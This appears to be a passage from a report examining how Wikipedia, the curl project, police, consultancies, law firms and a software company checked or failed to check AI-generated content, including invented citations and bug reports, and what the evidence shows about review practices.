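Broader bans followed in early 2026. In February the German Wikipedia prohibited posting text that a language model had created or edited, including on discussion pages, and allowed permanent blocks for repeat offenders. The vote was 208 to 108, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. On 20 March the English edition banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Information Age reports that vote as 40 to 2. Adair's (2026) *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* notes that the previous English guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch.

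English Wikipedia's ban allows some uses. Editors may ask a model for basic improvements to their own writing and accept them after review, provided that the model adds no content of its own. They may also use machine translation to translate articles from other language editions. A total ban would have been simpler to state, but editors would have lost help that rarely introduces new claims, and they could seldom have proved that someone had used a model to correct punctuation.

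Violations of the narrower ban are also hard to prove, so the English edition judges the person's record. According to Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal, once editors have determined that someone has a history of AI use, others may undo that person's edits without reviewing each one and may propose deleting pages that the person wrote almost alone. Anyone may restore the text, but may first have to check that the sources support it, decide whether it belongs in the article and rewrite it where necessary.

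This moves the work from the people cleaning up to the people who want to keep the text. It also removes accurate edits along with false ones, and nobody may care enough about an obscure article to restore the accurate ones. If editors misjudge a person, they could remove a lot of sound work.

The number of deleted pages would not show how often this happens, because a deletion can be a mistake. Editors could find out by having people who did not know the text's history check the claims in a random sample of removed text. The scale of machine writing is also uncertain. Huang et al. (2026), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, put the influence of language models at about 1% in certain categories of article, a figure that covers both good and bad text.

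### How curl was flooded with false reports

The software project curl makes a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that there are about 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw, or vulnerability, and the maintainers have to take each report seriously because a real flaw could affect many people.

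From April 2019, curl ran a bug bounty that paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. The share of reports that were correct fell from over 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025, as the project received AI-written reports of imaginary flaws as well as poor reports written by people.

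Each vulnerability report occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person security team, often for half an hour and sometimes for up to three hours. Even at half an hour each, a report took 1.5 to 2 hours of their combined time. At that rate, the team spent about 10 to 13 hours for every real vulnerability when 15% of reports were correct, and 30 to 40 hours when 5% were. Some members might have only three hours a week for curl.

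Stenberg tried several ways to discourage bad reports. According to the Linux news site LWN, a form asked reporters to declare their use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowered the reputation of people whose reports curl rejected, but newcomers had no reputation to lose.

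The project could have refused all AI-assisted reports, but Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good ones that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. He also considered charging a fee to submit a report, but rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work and the fee could put off people with real findings.

The curl project ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. By late 2024 the average reward was about $1,220, so a report with a 1 in 100 chance of being right was worth about $12, a fair return on something a model could write in minutes.

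### Removing a reward or punishing an error

Punishment works only if maintainers can identify the offender and the offender has something to lose. Removing the reward for reports affects everyone, including people who return under a new name, and nobody has to decide whether a machine wrote a report. But honest researchers also lose the chance to be paid. The most successful of them had earned $29,620 for 25 reports by late 2024.

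Ending the bounty seemed to work at first, as reports fell substantially in February. However, curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so some people may not have known where to send reports. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports, because GitHub's system lacked features the team needed.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports then rose to about double the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities. In one week in April, the team received seven reports and confirmed one. By the time of a later post, *The pressure*, more than one report was arriving each day.

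There is only weak evidence that ending the bounty improved the reports. When Stenberg asked other maintainers on social media, people from more than 20 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, described the same trend. His informal poll suggests that better AI tools explain much of the improvement. Money also cannot fully explain the original flood of reports, because HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful rise at comparable projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails. Removing the reward may have driven away some opportunists, but it did not reduce the number of reports for long.

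The remaining errors are mostly exaggerations. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that Anthropic's automated scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November 2026. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a suggested fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The reports may look slightly worse than earlier ones because the project had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

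Ignoring such reports would be dangerous. In September the same service had helped an Anthropic researcher find one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's device. Stenberg now says invented reports have practically disappeared and the harder problem is the large number of good ones. The maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports throughout July to recover. Like arXiv's cap on submissions, the pause limited their workload without separating good material from bad. Since 26 October they have asked people to report less serious flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess them. This also gives attackers more time to use the information.

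### Who pays, and what can be undone

The broadcasters spent journalists' time on the audit, which gave the AI companies a free list of faults. The audit could not undo the harm from a wrong answer, because someone who had asked a chatbot about the pope and then closed it would probably never see a correction. Preventing errors in news answers is therefore more valuable than finding them afterwards.

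Volunteers do most of the checking on Wikipedia. They can undo a bad edit in seconds, and administrators can restore a page deleted by mistake, so editors can remove doubtful text first and examine it later. This works less well once a false claim has spread, because removing it from Wikipedia does not remove it from websites, essays or chatbot answers that have copied it.

The maintainers of curl cannot safely throw out reports unread, because a real flaw that they dismiss could stay in billions of devices. False reports waste their time but harm no users if rejected. If the maintainers release a bad fix, they can publish another version, but they can't make everyone install it.

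Software maintainers can ask people who report flaws to do more of the work. Stenberg wants each report to begin with a short explanation written by a person and to include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw. Reproducers used to be difficult to write, but AI tools can now often produce one after a prompt or two. A maintainer can run the reproducer to see whether the problem exists, but must still judge how much it matters by considering whether anyone would ever use curl the way the program does.

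## Case reports and surveys from workplaces

Several people in an organisation usually see a document before it goes out, and any of them could check it. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, official inquiries, court orders and released correspondence show where someone could have stopped a false claim.

### A football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham decided to bar supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, citing, among other risks, disorder around the club's match in Amsterdam a year earlier. After public criticism the group met again on 24 October, and the police gave it a written report. The evidence in the report included a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

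The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search, and that officers had used Copilot without authorisation. The match did not cause the original ban, because it first appeared a week later. But the committee found that some of the questionable claims in an earlier police letter about Amsterdam, dated 10 October, also came from an AI search.

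Whoever ran the search could have exposed the error by looking up West Ham's past results. The force's intelligence staff could have caught it next, but Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that some of the material had not passed through the force's intelligence structure and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Senior officers then approved the report.

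The advisory group was the last check, and it made the problem worse. On 9 October its chair asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale", and they replied with the letter of 10 October, which added more claims, some of them false. The group could instead have asked for the source of each claim, or compared the police account with the official Dutch reports.

People made some of the report's errors themselves, and a ban on Copilot would not have corrected those. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, lists eight inaccuracies in the report. It gave the number of Dutch officers deployed as 5,000, but Dutch commanders told his inspectors it was 1,200. The chief constable later called the higher figure a "professional assumption". The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. According to the Dutch police, the only person thrown into the water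 was a Maccabi supporter, and the force already had official reports confirming this. Cooke blames confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

The force was also slow to trace the claim. On 1 December the chief constable told MPs that the claim came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Others in the force had disclosed the use of Copilot by then, but he did not correct his evidence until 12 January. If the force had noted the source beside each claim, it could have answered the MPs' question in minutes.

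The Home Affairs Committee recommended that the next chief constable make transparency and attention to detail a priority. It also asked a government review to consider the level of challenge that advisory groups should be equipped to provide. Testing whether either change works would require tracing each claim in a sample of later police reports to its source.

### Invented references in a government report

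Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte in December 2024 to review a computer system that applies rules to welfare recipients. The A$440,000 report contained nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*).

Letters that DEWR released under freedom of information law show that Deloitte used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case. These may have seemed like clerical tasks that needed no expert review. Whoever did them could have caught the errors by opening each source.

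DEWR had its own chance to catch the false references three days before delivery. On 1 July 2025, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 faults, which appears among DEWR's released emails. Nine concerned broken links in footnotes. The official called them formatting issues, which was reasonable because six of the nine links just contained a stray space. But several of the false references had no link, so testing links could not have exposed them.

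An academic noticed the errors after publication and contacted a journalist, who wrote to DEWR in August. Lisa Burton Crawford, a legal scholar, confirmed that two works listed under her name did not exist. A check of each reference followed, recorded in a table that DEWR also released. The check seems to have missed an error, since it marked as accurate two citations of the same article that name different journals, perhaps because the checker stopped after finding the title.

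The table also lists possible replacements for the false references. For an invented article about choice and responsibility in social security, it lists a real article by the same author about the structure of the information commissioner's office. Such a replacement gives the reader something to look up, but it does not show that the original claim had any support.

Deloitte then carried out a review under its chief risk officer and delivered a corrected report on 26 September. It told DEWR that the corrections did not affect its findings. The page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections on 3 February 2026, so the first review had not resolved all the problems.

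Deloitte's internal policy on telling clients about AI use did not prevent the problem, because staff did not follow it. DEWR had agreed to AI analysis of computer code but did not know that AI was also used for citations. According to Deloitte's letter, the corrected report describes the approved use in its methodology, but Deloitte thought a different use had probably caused the errors.

Deloitte refunded A$97,587, less than a quarter of the fee, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Checking would have cost far less. Checking 100 references at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours, which would cost A$2,500 at an assumed rate of A$300 an hour. Counting only refunds, checking every report would pay for itself if it prevented one refund of this size in every 39 reports. A firm that thinks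 such errors are rarer than that may decide not to check, especially if it ignores the harm to its clients.

### A policy of meticulous review

In January 2025 a jury returned a $24 million verdict against the Chicago Housing Authority, according to the later sanctions order, *Jordan v. CHA* (2025). The authority's lawyers asked the judge to reconsider and cited an Illinois Supreme Court decision called Mack v. Anderson. HeplerBroom's *Fake Law, Real Trouble* reports that no such decision exists.

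The law firm Goldberg Segalla had once required lawyers to get approval from its leadership and IT department before using AI in briefs. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* reports that by the time of this filing, the firm had a looser policy requiring them to "meticulously review" the output. The partner who drafted the passage had 11 years' experience and had published a warning about unverified AI output. She used ChatGPT and did not look up the case. She told the judge that she hadn't understood it could invent case law, and that she knew other partners would review the brief.

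They did review it, but the lead lawyer said he had not considered checking the cases part of his final review. The policy required the person who used AI to review its output meticulously, while the later reviewers read a finished brief. Any of them could have caught the citation by searching for it.

The firm had another chance to find its errors when the opposing lawyers reported that the case seemed to be invented. It apologised, described an "exhaustive investigation" and attributed the error to one lawyer. The opposing lawyers then found 14 places where the cited cases did not support the brief, as well as invented material in two earlier filings. The judge treated the firm's failure to disclose the full extent of the errors as more serious than the original mistake. He ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and the lead lawyer $10,000, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned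 for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*. The firm had fired the drafter in June.

Goldberg Segalla told the court that it had undertaken to re-educate its lawyers about AI. Mondaq reports no test of whether this changed how they work. Several of the firm's lawyers had published articles on the danger, so ignorance was only part of the problem. Requiring one named person to open every cited case would address the failure more directly. The firm could test this rule by occasionally planting a false citation in a draft and recording whether anyone finds it before the filing date.

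### A correction that needed checking

The Louisiana case differs because a law clerk checked the draft. In Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers, a personal injury lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyer used Claude to write a brief and asked the clerk to review it, and the clerk found invented quotations. The lawyer then asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it again, The Straits Times reports. The judge found that seven quotations attributed to earlier rulings were either missing from those rulings or misrepresented.

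The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes the order, in which the judge finds it "difficult to fathom" that the lawyer relied only on Claude to repair the brief. When a model replaces an invented quotation, the replacement can also be false. The lawyer could have copied the quotations from the rulings himself or given the revised draft back to the clerk.

The clerk's discovery also gave reason to doubt the rest of the brief. If 3 of the first 10 quotations in a draft are false, a reviewer should check all the others against their sources, because the writer was clearly not copying from the sources. A workflow that ends when someone reports an error leaves out this wider check. It should continue until someone has checked the corrected version.

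The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal work. The penalties may teach him to distrust the tool, but a clerk had already warned him that this draft was unreliable.

### Diffusion of responsibility

People tend to do less when others share a duty, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In the Illinois case, the drafter relied on the reviewers, and at least one reviewer relied on the drafter. The advisory group in Birmingham likewise accepted information from a partner organisation, expecting the partner to have done its own checks.

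Extra reviewers can therefore make an error more likely to get through. Suppose a lawyer working alone opens the cited cases 90% of the time, leaving a 10% chance that nobody checks them. If three lawyers share a brief, and each opens the cases only half the time because the others might do it, that chance rises to 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

The division of work between firms can have the same effect. Lawyers from outside an area often work with a local lawyer admitted to the court there. The Straits Times reported that in a 2026 Mississippi case, a federal judge fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 over briefs that cited nonexistent cases, and warned about the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel". Ropes & Gray's list of court rulings on AI includes an October 2025 case in which a Louisiana lawyer admitted that he had not checked the citations in the final draft.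 His explanation also mentioned a law clerk and another lawyer.

These cases show that a brief can truthfully be described as "reviewed by three partners" when nobody opened the sources, though they don't establish how often shared review fails. Giving each reviewer a different task would help, with one person opening the sources, another testing the argument and a third checking the figures.

### What users say about checking

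Interviews can help explain why people who know about hallucinations stop checking. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 36 graduate students who worked as researchers at an American university. The hour-long interviews took place between May and September 2025. Thirty-five of the students used language models, mostly for writing, summaries and quick questions.

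Viana and colleagues describe a repeating cycle. A failure, such as an invented source, makes the user aware of a risk. The user responds with a safeguard, such as routinely verifying answers or not using the model for certain tasks. Some risk remains, and the user finds a reason to accept it. The reason may be that the task is unimportant, that the tool saves time, or that colleagues who use it will otherwise get ahead. For students whose first language is not English, it may also be that the tool puts them on more equal terms with native speakers. The user then continues until another failure restarts the cycle.

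If this account is right, people adjust their checking to the errors they notice. A user who misses an invented reference gets no signal to check more carefully. Selective summaries would be especially unlikely to prompt more checking, because they seldom produce an obvious failure.

Many users in this account distrusted the models but felt they had to keep using them, so continued use does not necessarily mean that people are satisfied with a tool. Viana and colleagues call the work of auditing output "invisible labor", because usage records do not show it and institutions seldom count it. A manager who sees only that a report took two hours instead of six might assign more reports, leaving less time for the checking that made the first report safe to use.

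The study is small, and graduate students may check more carefully than other workers because their reputations depend on accuracy. It also relies on self-reports. Viana and colleagues tried to get franker answers by asking participants about their friends' use of the models as well as their own, but nobody compared the answers with records of which sources the participants had opened.

Company rules have the same weakness. Goldberg Segalla required meticulous review, and Deloitte required staff to tell clients about AI use, but in both cases people didn't follow the rule. Surveys that ask about AI use don't measure how closely people read the output. For example, over 70% of developers in a 2026 Stack Overflow survey, cited in the software study below, reported using AI daily.

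### Checking when output doubles

Software companies keep better records of checking than most employers. A developer who wants to change the code submits a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before someone merges the change into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used these records to study 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

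In the tenth month, output reached 2.09 times its earlier level. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
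| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company also had more active developers, so the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before the target, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review.

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, or it may take a few seconds, and the company's records look the same in either case. An auditor who counted approvals would therefore overestimate how much checking was done.

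Some evidence suggests that reviewers still paid attention to machine-written code. After allowing for size, author and month, He and colleagues found that AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. They were about as likely as others to get a human review. The main change was that total volume grew faster than people's capacity to examine it.

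AI may not have caused all of the increase in output, because developers chose when to start using the tools and the company was changing in other ways. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.46 times its previous level. The company was unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on spending, so other employers may see smaller gains and a smaller burden on reviewers.

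### What merge and revert rates measure

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only slightly, and the share that reverted earlier changes did not rise. Both results are reassuring, but neither directly measures code quality.

The merge rate measures how many changes get through review. If reviewers approve everything without reading it, the rate will be high however bad the code is. A stable merge rate is therefore little evidence of stable code quality when a company has made review more lenient or handed it to a program. This company handed review to a program on a large scale, and late in the study it also began approving some changes automatically.

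Reverts are more informative because they happen after merging, but somebody has to notice a fault and decide to undo the change. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead, and some faults stay hidden for months. Reverts can also fall as a share of all pull requests while their number rises. At April 2026 levels of AI use, He and colleagues estimate, reverts per developer had grown 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Users might care more about the number of faults than the share.

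Bug fixes per developer grew even faster, to 2.6 times their earlier number. Developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old faults, or they may have been repairing new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no records linking each fix to the fault it repaired. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the code than to add a feature there, but they call this comparison coarse.

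None of these measures covers service failures or code that works but is hard for the next developer to understand. The company could learn more by asking experienced engineers to look for faults in a random sample of changes merged before and after the target, without telling them when or how each change was written. It could then compare the faults found in changes that had a human review with comments, an approval without comments or only an automated review. The engineers' time would add to the cost of checking, and He and colleagues' cost figures already leave out reviewers' time. In those figures, spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.
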